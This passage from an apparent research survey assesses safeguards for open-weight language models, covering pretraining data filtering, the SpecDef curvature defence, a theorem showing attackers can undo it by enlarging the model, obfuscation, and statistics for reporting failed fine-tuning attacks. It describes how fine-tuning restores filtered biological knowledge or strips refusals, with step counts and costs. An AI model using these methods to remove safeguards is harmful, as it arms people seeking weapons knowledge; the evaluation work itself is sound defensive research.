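or about 8.5% of the 550 billion used in training. One complete training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, so training on all the removed text would take about 1,300. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $2,700. The true price is probably much lower, since more than half of the removed documents may have been irrelevant. It would rise with the size of the model.

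*Deep Ignorance* predicts that attackers will find good data harder to obtain than computing power. It notes that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and suggests that dangerous material would be harder to assemble. However, the papers used in the attack were already published, so much of that money must have paid for experts to select them and write questions. An attacker who knows the field could do some of this work alone, but would also need the model's help less.

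### Finer filters and smaller models

Later researchers have studied filtering in smaller models, mostly using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Models can learn from brief passages in documents about something else, as GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A document filter has to either discard the whole document or leave the passage in.

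Among models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering had a larger effect on the larger ones. At 1.8 billion, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It was also ten times as resistant to adversarial fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models of protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at modeling viral proteins but no worse at modeling others,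 and the larger models lost more.

Even when filtering has such large effects before an attack, a small amount of fine-tuning can undo it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained their own filtered models, with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this level fastest. After document filtering, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens, equivalent to 16 papers of the average length in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. After token filtering, it needed 230,000.

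Sixteen papers can't cover much of medicine, and the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so the filtered model may have caught up partly by adapting to the style of research papers. Prediction loss is a convenient measure for models too small to do well on exams, but as with the WMDP questions, a model can improve on it without learning the facts that matter.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to strengthen filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they took one training step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. This raised the number of tokens an attacker needed about twentyfold in the largest model, from 100,000 to 2.09 million, but only threefold in the smallest. Applying a standard unlearning method to the largest filtered model after training raised the number by about half. General ability suffered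 little, although the largest model became somewhat worse at biology than with filtering alone. But even the largest model is small, and fine-tuning it on 2.09 million tokens would take about a minute and a half on the GPU assumed in the earlier cost estimates.

Whether filtering protects much larger models is still unclear. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile the positive results with negative ones from OpenAI, and wants researchers to measure how the effect changes with scale. A reader replied that a truly intelligent model would work out dangerous chemistry or biology from the harmless parts of those subjects. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released its own open-weight models, calls the use of data curation to reduce dangerous capabilities "an active research question rather than an established solution".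 The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered fewer than half of the corrected questions, so experiments on it can't show whether a model capable enough to help an expert could reconstruct the knowledge its developer had filtered out.

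## Whether resistance to fine-tuning can be proved

Tests of a safeguard cover only the attacks someone has tried. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, so a proof that a model resists fine-tuning would be much stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. Software engineers already prove properties of real products, and their experience shows what such a proof can contain.

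### What a software proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs may do. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its developers wrote an exact description of how the kernel should behave and proved that the C code always follows it. The proof rules out whole classes of errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it. Building the kernel took about two person-years and verifying it took twenty, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*.

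A computer checks every step of the seL4 proof, so users don't have to trust the people who wrote it. They do have to trust its assumptions, which originally included that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware all worked correctly. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the seL4 project, presents a complete list of assumptions as an advantage, because users can then check a few small, specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. The project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions, which are much more likely to cause problems.

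Such proofs take far less work with AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem covered a fuzz test, a small program that developers already use to feed a library random data and look for crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a memory error or a failed internal check. A separate program checked the proofs, which were typically about 600,000 lines long.

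Lim and colleagues list three things that a user of these proofs must still trust: the statement of the theorem, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker with the computer it runs on. They illustrate the risk of trusting the statement with a small library for reading data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the input as a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. A proof that this test never crashes is correct, but the theorem doesn't cover a second read. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, as the library allows, runs 16 bytes past the end of the data.

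The other trusted parts can fail too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system, with the help of AI agents, and found 11 bugs in xv6 and another in the processor model its proof relied on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language used for both the program and its proof.

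These theorems all cover every input to a fixed program, but fine-tuning an open-weight model changes the program itself. A proof that the released weights never give a harmful answer to any prompt would no longer apply after one step of fine-tuning. A proof of durability would have to cover every change within the attacker's budget and show that none produces a model that is both harmful and capable. It would also need an exact definition of "harmful". Helping someone build a weapon is harder to define than writing outside a block of memory, so a theorem has to use a stand-in such as the loss on a set of examples.

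### From curvature to training time

Rosati and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of how many steps an attacker needs to lower such a loss, and how a developer could raise that number before release. Their answer depends on curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights change.

The Hessian, $H$, is the table of all second derivatives of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1(H)$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. A loss is called $L$-smooth if, for any two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

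$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta') \rVert \le L \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert.$$

The constant $L$ is therefore an upper bound on the curvature, so it is at least $\sigma_1(H)$. It also limits the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $L$, a learning rate above $2/L$ makes each step overshoot the minimum by more than the last, as in the one-parameter illustration of TAR's early instability. The usual safe choice is $1/L$.

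Let $\theta_0$ be the released weights, $\theta_*$ the weights the attacker's training is heading for, and $k$ the number of steps. For plain gradient descent on any $L$-smooth loss, Rosati and colleagues give

$$k \ge \frac{\left( L \, \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert \right)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

as the number of steps that brings the length of the gradient down to $\epsilon$. They also consider the best case for the attacker, a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries momentum over from earlier steps. No method that uses only gradients has a substantially better guarantee for all such losses. The bound is then

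$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L \, \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum.

Suppose that the distance $\lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert$ is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the curvature $L$ is 100. The accelerated bound gives $\sqrt{10{,}000} - 1 = 99$ steps. If the developer could make $L$ 10,000 times as large without changing anything else, the bound would give $\sqrt{100{,}000{,}000} - 1 = 9{,}999$ steps. That is about 100 times as many steps, or between six and seven bits of extra work in cryptographic terms.

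### Enough steps and necessary steps

These formulas look like a minimum on the attacker's effort, but their derivation shows only that so many steps are enough. For the accelerated method, it starts from the known guarantee

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_k) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_*) \le \frac{2L \, \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_* \rVert^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

and finds the $k$ at which the right-hand side equals $\epsilon$. The loss may get there much sooner.

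The bound for plain gradient descent shows how much slack there can be. With 10,000 times the curvature, it gives 100 million times as many steps. But an earlier line of the same derivation implies that

$$k = \frac{2L \left[ \mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_*) \right]}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps are already enough, and this number grows only in proportion to $L$ if the starting and final losses stay the same. Optimization theory does contain true minimums, because on some convex losses every gradient method needs a number of steps that grows with $\sqrt{L}$. Nobody has shown that the harmful loss of a language model is one of those cases, and it isn't convex anyway. Nguyen and colleagues noticed a similar gap in earlier work on condition numbers.

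The argument about the learning rate is stronger. Suppose the attacker wants to move the weights in a direction with curvature 1, while another direction has curvature 10,000. Training is stable only if the learning rate stays below 0.0002. Each step of plain gradient descent then covers less than 0.02% of the remaining distance in the attacker's direction, so halving that distance takes about 3,500 steps. Without the sharply curved direction, a learning rate of 1 would cover the whole distance in one step.

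### How SpecDef raises curvature

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, creates sharply curved directions on purpose. It does so through the singular values of the weight matrices. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any of them. In a network with several layers, parts of the Hessian are products of matrices, $ABC$, in which $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ contain the effects of the data and the other layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that

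$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c \, s_A \, s_C \, \sigma_1(B).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$, which can be chosen to make the bound as high as possible. The factor $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the directions that the matrices stretch line up. If the other factors stay the same, multiplying $\sigma_1(B)$ by 1,000 also multiplies the minimum curvature by 1,000.

If the directions don't line up at all, $c$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. In experiments with small three-layer networks, the bound was fairly close to the measured curvature, averaging 309 against 580 when $\sigma_1(B)$ was set to 1,000. The proof also assumes the model is still far from fitting the attacker's data. Towards the end of training, another component of the curvature can dominate and partly offset the effect.

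A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how the curvature of the loss can rise while the model's answers stay the same. The model multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and an attacker wants the product $uv$ to equal $t$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv - t)^2$, and its curvature with respect to $u$, which is the second derivative, is $v^2$. With $u = v = 1$, the curvature is 1. With $u = 0.01$ and $v = 100$, the product is still 1, so the model gives the same answers, but the curvature is 10,000.

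SpecDef makes a similar change to large matrices. It selects a few layers, multiplies their largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, and adds a layer that shrinks the affected signals by the same factor. In the two-number model, the attacker loses nothing from the change, because $u$ now has to move only a hundredth as far. $L$ grows by a factor of 10,000 and the squared distance shrinks by the same factor, so the accelerated bound stays the same. In a real model, the protection has to come from the directions with smaller singular values, which SpecDef doesn't rescale. The attacker must move as far as before in those directions but can take only tiny steps.

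Rosati and colleagues also observe that many language models stop learning when the learning rate falls below a certain level, because the updates become too small to have any numerical effect. They choose $\alpha$ to push the largest stable learning rate below that level, so any rate the attacker picks either wrecks the model or is too low to train it. However, this minimum learning rate was observed in particular models and training software, and no theorem guarantees it.

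### Tests of SpecDef

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues tried to restore biological knowledge that an earlier unlearning method had removed from Llama-3.1-8B. Without SpecDef, the model's WMDP-Bio score passed 60% after 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at $\alpha$ = 10,000, the model broke down within about 20 steps in all three runs at each of the five learning rates. They defined a breakdown as a doubling of perplexity and counted it as a success for the defence.

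Most of the tests used AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimizers that adjust for curvature or for the geometry of the weight matrices, which might have worked better. Sophia failed in every run at a multiplier of 1,000 and AdaHessian in every run at 10,000. Muon did best, but failed in every run at 100,000. These are useful adaptive tests, particularly because such optimizers had easily overcome earlier safeguards.

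Before any attack, SpecDef changed the model's scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks by no more than one point, even with a multiplier of one billion. In exact arithmetic, the scores wouldn't have changed at all.

The results for refusals were less favourable. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails and stopped each run when harmfulness passed 60% or the model broke down. At the lowest learning rate, the model without SpecDef took an average of 293 steps to pass 60%. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, runs ended after an average of 13 steps, and at least one of the three ended because the attack succeeded. The same multiplier had blocked the recovery of biological knowledge, but it made this attack many times faster. At three of the other four learning rates, at least one run also succeeded. Of the multipliers tested on this task, only 1,000,000 broke the model in every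 run.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that raising $\alpha$ can speed up training at first, because it also enlarges the gradients, and they intend SpecDef for multipliers high enough to make training break down. The theorem doesn't tell the developer how high that is, so they propose finding out by experiment as part of a certification process. The developer then has to rely again on testing against known attacks, and a multiplier too low to stop an untested attack could help the attacker.

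SpecDef also obstructs harmless training. A hospital teaching the model to write medical notes would run into the same instability as someone trying to remove its refusals. RepNoise and TAR were designed to keep models trainable for ordinary purposes, and allowing such training is one of the main reasons to release weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later methods can restrict the effect to particular kinds of data.

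### The limit theorem

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an informed attacker can undo this kind of protection with little effort. They first show that a developer must change the weight matrices to raise curvature without limit while keeping the model's outputs the same. The proof assumes a feed-forward network, in which data passes through the layers in order, and inputs of limited size. It also assumes that the operations between the weight matrices don't greatly magnify differences and have limited curvature. Under some further technical conditions, the result extends to common designs such as transformers, the networks behind current language models.

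Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the protected model. The theorem states that an attacker can convert the model into an equivalent one in which no singular value is larger than

$$M^{1/k},$$

at the cost of making it about $k$ times as large. If $M$ is one million, doubling the size brings the largest singular value down to 1,000, tripling it gives 100, and a model six times as large gets it down to 10. The developer can square $M$ at almost no cost, but this only doubles the $k$ that the attacker needs. In other words, the attacker's cost grows with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier.

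They tested this on a chat model with 360 million parameters. Applying SpecDef to all its layers enlarged it to 876 million. With a multiplier of 10 million, restoring fast training required a model with 4.99 billion parameters. Training could still run on one ordinary graphics card, although memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

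The theorem sets an upper limit on the work an attacker needs to do, but no lower limit. Rosati and colleagues think a general attack that takes less work is unlikely, but they don't prove it, and they concede that SpecDef isn't designed to hide its changes from someone who knows what to look for. A developer therefore can't promise that every attacker will need to do even this modest amount of work.

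Rosati and colleagues conclude that every safeguard that works by slowing down harmful training is open to the same kind of attack. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their theorem, which covers only methods that raise curvature. A developer might also try to trap the attacker's training in a bad local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is still high but every small step makes it higher, or move the released weights further from the ones the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues reject both ideas on the basis of earlier research. Bad minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and training can escape from them. Pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to push them away have not worked. These are good reasons for pessimism, but they don't prove that every possible defence will fail.

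The theorem doesn't establish whether data filtering or SEAM will withstand fine-tuning. Data filtering withholds information from the model that the attacker must then supply, and enlarging the model doesn't provide it. SEAM is meant to ruin the model's general ability during an attack, so its success doesn't depend only on speed.

### A key and a hard problem

Even without the limit theorem, the bounds for SpecDef would not amount to a cryptographic proof, because they cover only training by gradient methods. A cryptographic reduction covers every attack that stays within a time limit. To construct such a reduction, the designer of a safeguard would need a secret and a hard problem that keeps it hidden from the attacker.

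In ordinary encryption, only people with the secret key can read a message. Honest users and attackers download the same open-weight model, so both would have any key in the file. Public-key cryptography offers a possible way around this. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, which is enough information, in principle, to work out the primes. Only the difficulty of factoring keeps them secret. A developer could similarly transform the weights using secret random numbers, publish the result and delete the numbers. The safeguard would hold as long as undoing the transformation without those numbers took too much work.

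SpecDef has no such secret. The closest things to a key are the choice of layers and the multiplier, and an attacker can find signs of both in the published weights.

Choosing the hard problem is more difficult. It would have to be finding any model that is harmful and capable enough for an attacker, starting from the released weights. Making the original weights impossible to recover isn't enough, because an attacker doesn't need those particular weights. For RepNoise and TAR, Qi and colleagues found that fairly ordinary fine-tuning produces a sufficiently harmful and capable model. Computer scientists have proved that training a neural network can be extremely hard in the worst case, but this doesn't help a developer, who needs a way to turn one particular useful model into a hard case. One hardness result that Rosati and colleagues cite even works against the developer, because it concerns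 the difficulty of finding a bad local minimum in which to trap an attacker.

RepNoise, TAR, SEAM and SpecDef all lack a reduction of this kind. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues still left cryptographic defences to future research. One possibility they mention is functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key compute one chosen function of encrypted data and learn nothing else about the data.

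### Program obfuscation

Cryptographers have spent decades studying a closely related question, which is whether a program can be scrambled so that it behaves the same way but is hard to understand. A compiler that does this is called an obfuscator. If a developer could scramble a model and its safeguard together, an attacker might be able to run the result but not separate the two.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet the strictest version of this goal for every program. That version requires that someone with the scrambled code can learn no more from it than from submitting inputs and reading the outputs. They constructed programs that cannot be protected this way. A simplified example stores a random password and a random reply, and returns the reply when given the password. When given another program, it runs that program on the password and reveals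 a secret if the output is the correct reply. Someone who can only submit inputs will almost certainly never guess the password or write a program that produces the correct reply. But anyone with the code, however scrambled, can enter the program into itself and obtain the secret.

This result rules out an obfuscator that works on all programs, and its proof uses programs built to defeat one. But cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate some simple programs, such as password checks, under suitable assumptions. The result also concerns hiding information, while a durable safeguard has to prevent useful modification. It therefore doesn't prove that durable safeguards for open-weight models are impossible.

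Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this for general programs, assuming that several well-studied problems are hard to solve. They proved that any successful attack on their construction could be used to solve one of those problems, and the weight-level safeguards have no such proof.

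In principle, this kind of scrambling could be useful for a model with suppressed knowledge. Call the model $P$, and suppose another program, $P'$, has the same size and gives exactly the same outputs but doesn't contain the knowledge. Nobody could tell the scrambled versions of $P$ and $P'$ apart, and anyone could make the scrambled version of $P'$ from $P'$ alone. An attacker could therefore extract no more from the scrambled model than from a program that doesn't contain the knowledge.

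It is hard to show that $P'$ exists. It would have to match $P$ on every possible input, so if even one prompt drew the knowledge out of $P$, the same prompt would draw it out of $P'$. Unlearned models often fail this condition, as the first TAR release did when Qi and colleagues merely put the questions in a chat format. Known constructions are also far too slow even for programs much simpler than a language model, and a large quantum computer would break one of the assumptions behind the 2020 result. An attacker could still distil the scrambled model into a new one and add the missing knowledge from other sources. Honest users could no longer fine-tune the model's weights in the ordinary way.

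## What failed attacks show and how to report them

Without a proof that covers every attack, a developer's main evidence that a safeguard survives fine-tuning is a record of failed attacks. A single success within the stated threat model refutes that claim. How much a failed attack supports it depends on how likely the same attack would have been to break a weaker safeguard. Forty failed attempts with a badly chosen learning rate can therefore be weaker evidence than one failed attempt by a skilled tester who spent a month studying the defence.

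*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that researchers refine security claims one counterexample at a time, treating them as Karl Popper treated scientific theories and Imre Lakatos treated mathematical theorems. TAR's designers did this when they cut their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

### Critics who can never be wrong

The same asymmetry makes it too easy for critics to call something insecure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute such a claim unless it includes a time limit. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't show the password is safe, because an attack may still come.

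Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a precaution is necessary for security. They would have to point to something that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a thing is secure. A new attack can justify adding a precaution, but no evidence can justify dropping one, so precautions accumulate. For example, Herley cites a calculation that using a different, moderately strong password for each of 100 accounts would require memorizing 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

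The same could happen in safeguard testing. After any failed attack, a reviewer can ask for more seeds, a second training program, another dataset or a bigger budget, and each request sounds reasonable because some safeguard might fail that test. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every variation takes too much computing and that nobody yet knows which attack settings a test needs and which are redundant. Ten options for each of four choices, such as the learning rate and the dataset, make 10,000 combinations. Running each combination with five seeds would cost $125,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters, at the earlier estimate of $2.50 a run, and roughly 50 times as much for a model 50 times as large.

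Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. "A sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because nobody can show that a tester has met it. The prediction that a safeguard will eventually fail can't be proven wrong, so a critic could instead predict that two experts with 10,000 hours of computing will break it within four weeks. Similarly, a reviewer who wants every developer to use a second training program could predict that the second program will break at least one in ten of the safeguards that survived the first, and withdraw the demand if it doesn't.

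The burden of proof is still on the developer who says that a safeguard is sufficient, not on the critics. Herley's argument only limits what a tester can reasonably demand once the developer has met the agreed terms.

### Five failures in five runs

Suppose that a tester repeats one attack with different seeds, and that the runs are independent and each has the same unknown chance $p$ of success. The probability that all $n$ runs fail is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound on $p$ the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

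$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five runs, the bound is about 45%. An attack that worked 45% of the time would fail five times in a row in about one series in 20, so five failures can't rule it out with the usual 95% confidence. A tester can also calculate how likely five runs are to expose an attack that works one time in five. The probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, so about a third of such tests would miss it.

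| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of exposing an attack that works one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 30 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

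The bound can also be expressed as a cost to the attacker. An attacker who repeats an attack until it works needs $1/p$ runs on average. If $n$ runs have failed and $p$ is therefore at most $3/n$, that average is at least $n/3$. Testers who spend about $750 on 299 failed runs can say with 95% confidence that repeating the same attack until it works would cost an average of at least $250, a third of what they spent. A lucky attacker would pay less than the average.

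These figures assume that the runs differ. The RepNoise team's original attack never shuffled the data, so five runs of it would have counted as one.

Failed runs also measure only the attack that the tester repeated. An attack with another dataset, schedule or training method may have a different success rate. For example, an attack with a learning rate of zero never changes the model, so it would fail 299 times out of 299 and give an upper bound of 1% on its success rate against any safeguard.

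Running the same attack on an undefended model exposes a worthless test like this one. It also makes a small number of runs more informative. Suppose an attack succeeds in all five runs on the undefended model and in none of five on the safeguarded model. If the safeguard made no difference, chance would put all five successes on the undefended model only once in 252 cases. Five runs on each model are therefore enough to show that the safeguard hinders this attack, but far too few to show that the attack rarely succeeds against it. If the attack had succeeded only twice on the undefended model and never on the safeguarded one, chance would produce that split 22% of the time.

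### How fuzzing estimates what is still hidden

Software testers have a similar problem on a much larger scale when they use a fuzzer, which tries millions of randomly altered inputs on a program. If none causes a crash, they have to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who use the species they have caught only once to estimate how much they have missed in a forest.

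In Böhme's version, each input is a captured animal and each path through the program's code is a species. If $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, and $n$ is the number of inputs so far, the chance that the next input takes a new path is approximately

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. It works because we can treat an input picked at random from the record as if it had come last. That input would have been a discovery if no other input took the same path, and the share of such inputs is $f_1/n$.

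Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new species, in this case a path, was therefore about 7 in a million. A new kind of crash would also count as a new species, so the chance that the next input would cause one was no higher. At about 1,500 inputs a second, the fuzzer could still expect a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes.

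If the inputs were always drawn in the same way, the surgeons' rule would give an even smaller upper bound on the chance of a crash, 3 in 63.6 million. But many fuzzers adapt by trying variations of any input that reaches a new path, so the chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, argue that testers then can't estimate the chance of a bug directly and should use the chance of finding anything new as an upper bound. They also found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't adapt substantially understate the risk. A tester who relied on one might stop orders of magnitude too early.

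The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider a tester who counts individual pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their invented example, the hundredth input enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches over 1,000 new pieces. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Their method counts the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's.

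### Random searches over fine-tuning settings

A tester could apply the same method to fine-tuning by drawing attack settings at random from a fixed range, running each attack and grouping the results by how the loss moved, which knowledge came back and how much general ability survived. Suppose all 200 runs fail, but 12 of them each produce a kind of result that no other run did. By the surgeons' rule, at most 1.5% of settings in the range succeed. The Good-Turing estimate gives a 6% chance that the next run will produce a new kind of result, which suggests the search should continue. The 12 runs are also good places to look for a weakness, since Qi and colleagues found one in TAR by examining an unusual spike in the attacker's loss.

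The method would work less well here than in fuzzing. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of most attacks on each model, whereas a fuzzer runs millions. The estimate's mean squared error is known to be at most $1/n$, so with 40 trials the typical error could be as large as 16 percentage points. In fuzzing, a program either takes a certain path or doesn't, but here the tester has to decide how different two damaged models must be to count as different kinds of result, and broader categories make the search look more complete. Hossain and colleagues also used earlier trials to choose later ones, which creates the same bias as in fuzzers that learn.

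Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the range of settings searched. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. A random search over full fine-tuning, for example, can't measure how often LoRA or pruning would succeed. The estimate could help a tester decide when to stop a random search, but it can't give the probability that an attacker will fail, because an attacker can go outside the range and doesn't have to choose settings at random.

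### Averages over attacks

The first version of the TAR paper averaged results over 28 attacks, which hid the success of LoRA because the attacks were alike. For the biology safeguard, Qi and colleagues counted 20 variations of fine-tuning on one dataset and eight attacks that used three other datasets. Only two of the 28 used LoRA.

An invented example with the same proportions shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model's WMDP-Bio score at 25%, the level of guessing, and two raise it to 60%. The average is

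$$\frac{26 \times 25\% + 2 \times 60\%}{28} = 27.5\%.$$

A reader who saw only this figure would think the safeguard had held almost perfectly, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked. The tester could also improve the average without changing the model. Adding 28 more variations of the failed attacks would lower it to 26.3%. Treating full fine-tuning and LoRA as two kinds of attack with equal weight would raise it to 42.5%. The worst-case result stays at 60% however many weak attacks the tester adds.

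The maximum score tends to overstate how well the best attack works, because the highest measurement is often high partly by chance. If 28 attacks all left the true score at 25%, and each measurement had an independent standard error of three points, the highest would typically be about 31%. A tester should therefore repeat the most successful attack and grade it on questions not used to select it. The average for each kind of attack is still worth reporting alongside the maximum.

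### Designers' tests and outsiders' tests

Designers often report that their safeguards resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the best safeguard had withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps in second-party tests. They added that methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

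Hossain and colleagues, citing this review, gave both figures in steps. The unit matters because one step can process many examples. At eight examples a step, 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps, but at 64 a step they take about 156. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in units. But some of it is real, because Qi and colleagues broke TAR with attacks far shorter than the 5,000 steps its designers first claimed it could withstand.

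Selective publication probably widens the gap between what designers and outsiders report. Designers publish a defence once it has survived their own attacks, so some published defences have faced only weak attacks. Outsiders can write a paper if they break a defence, but they have little to publish if they fail. A successful attack is still a valid refutation, but leaving out the failures hides how much effort an attack takes. If nine teams gave up before a tenth succeeded, a reader who knows only about the tenth will underestimate how hard the attack was to find.

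Publishing failed attacks would correct this and save later testers from repeating them. The report needs enough detail to show that the attempts were competent, although testers may have to withhold details of any that came close to working.

Independence matters because, as in cryptographic competitions, rivals want to find flaws that the designer would rather not find. Tests on a faulty copy of the defence prove nothing, so outside testers should use the released weights and check their understanding with the designers, as Qi and colleagues did. The developer should let them choose their own attacks and publish the results whatever they are.

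### What to report

A report on a safeguard should cover six things. The invented example below concerns a safeguard that suppresses biological knowledge. For this kind of safeguard, a better baseline than the original model is the same model after ordinary unlearning, without the training meant to make the unlearning durable. The original is a poor baseline because it never lost the knowledge.

| Item | What to state | Example |
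|---|---|---|
| Search effort | All the attacks tried, including trial runs, how the testers chose the settings, and the computing time and labour | 1,550 runs over 200 settings, drawn at random and then refined by hand; 1,900 hours on a named chip; two experts for four weeks |
| Seeds | The number of different seeds for each setting and how many runs succeeded | 60 seeds for each of the ten most promising settings and five for each of the others, with no successes |
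| Worst case | The most harmful result among models that stayed capable, measured again on fresh questions, with the averages for each kind of attack beside it | 38% on WMDP-Bio, and 36% on fresh questions; averages of 27% for full fine-tuning and 33% for LoRA |
| Undefended baseline | The result of the same attacks on a model without the durable safeguard | 66% after ordinary unlearning and the same worst-case attack |
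| Failed attacks | The result of every run, and why the testers think the most promising attacks failed | A table of all 1,550 results, with the loss curves of the ten most promising settings |
| Independent testers | Who they were, who paid them, what they knew about the defence, and whether they could choose the attacks and publish freely | A university team, paid by the developer, with the code and training data, a free choice of attacks and the right to publish |

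## Protecting something the attacker already holds

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study it on their own computer for as long as they like, with nobody watching. Makers of smart cards, DVDs and payment apps have worked under similar conditions for decades, because their customers hold the object that contains the secret. Their problem is closer to that of weight-level safeguards than ordinary encryption is, since someone intercepting an encrypted message normally doesn't have the key.

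### Smart cards

A smart card contains a small processor that should use a secret key without revealing it. Pay-TV companies gave these cards to customers to control which channels subscribers could watch. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) wrote that the critical question about any such device is whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to it. One of their examples is a security module that banks used to check customers' PINs. A service engineer could have disabled its alarm on one visit and taken the keys on the next. Banks accepted this weakness because they kept the modules in a supervised computer room and closely controlled the visits. A pay-TV company has no such control over a card in a subscriber's home.

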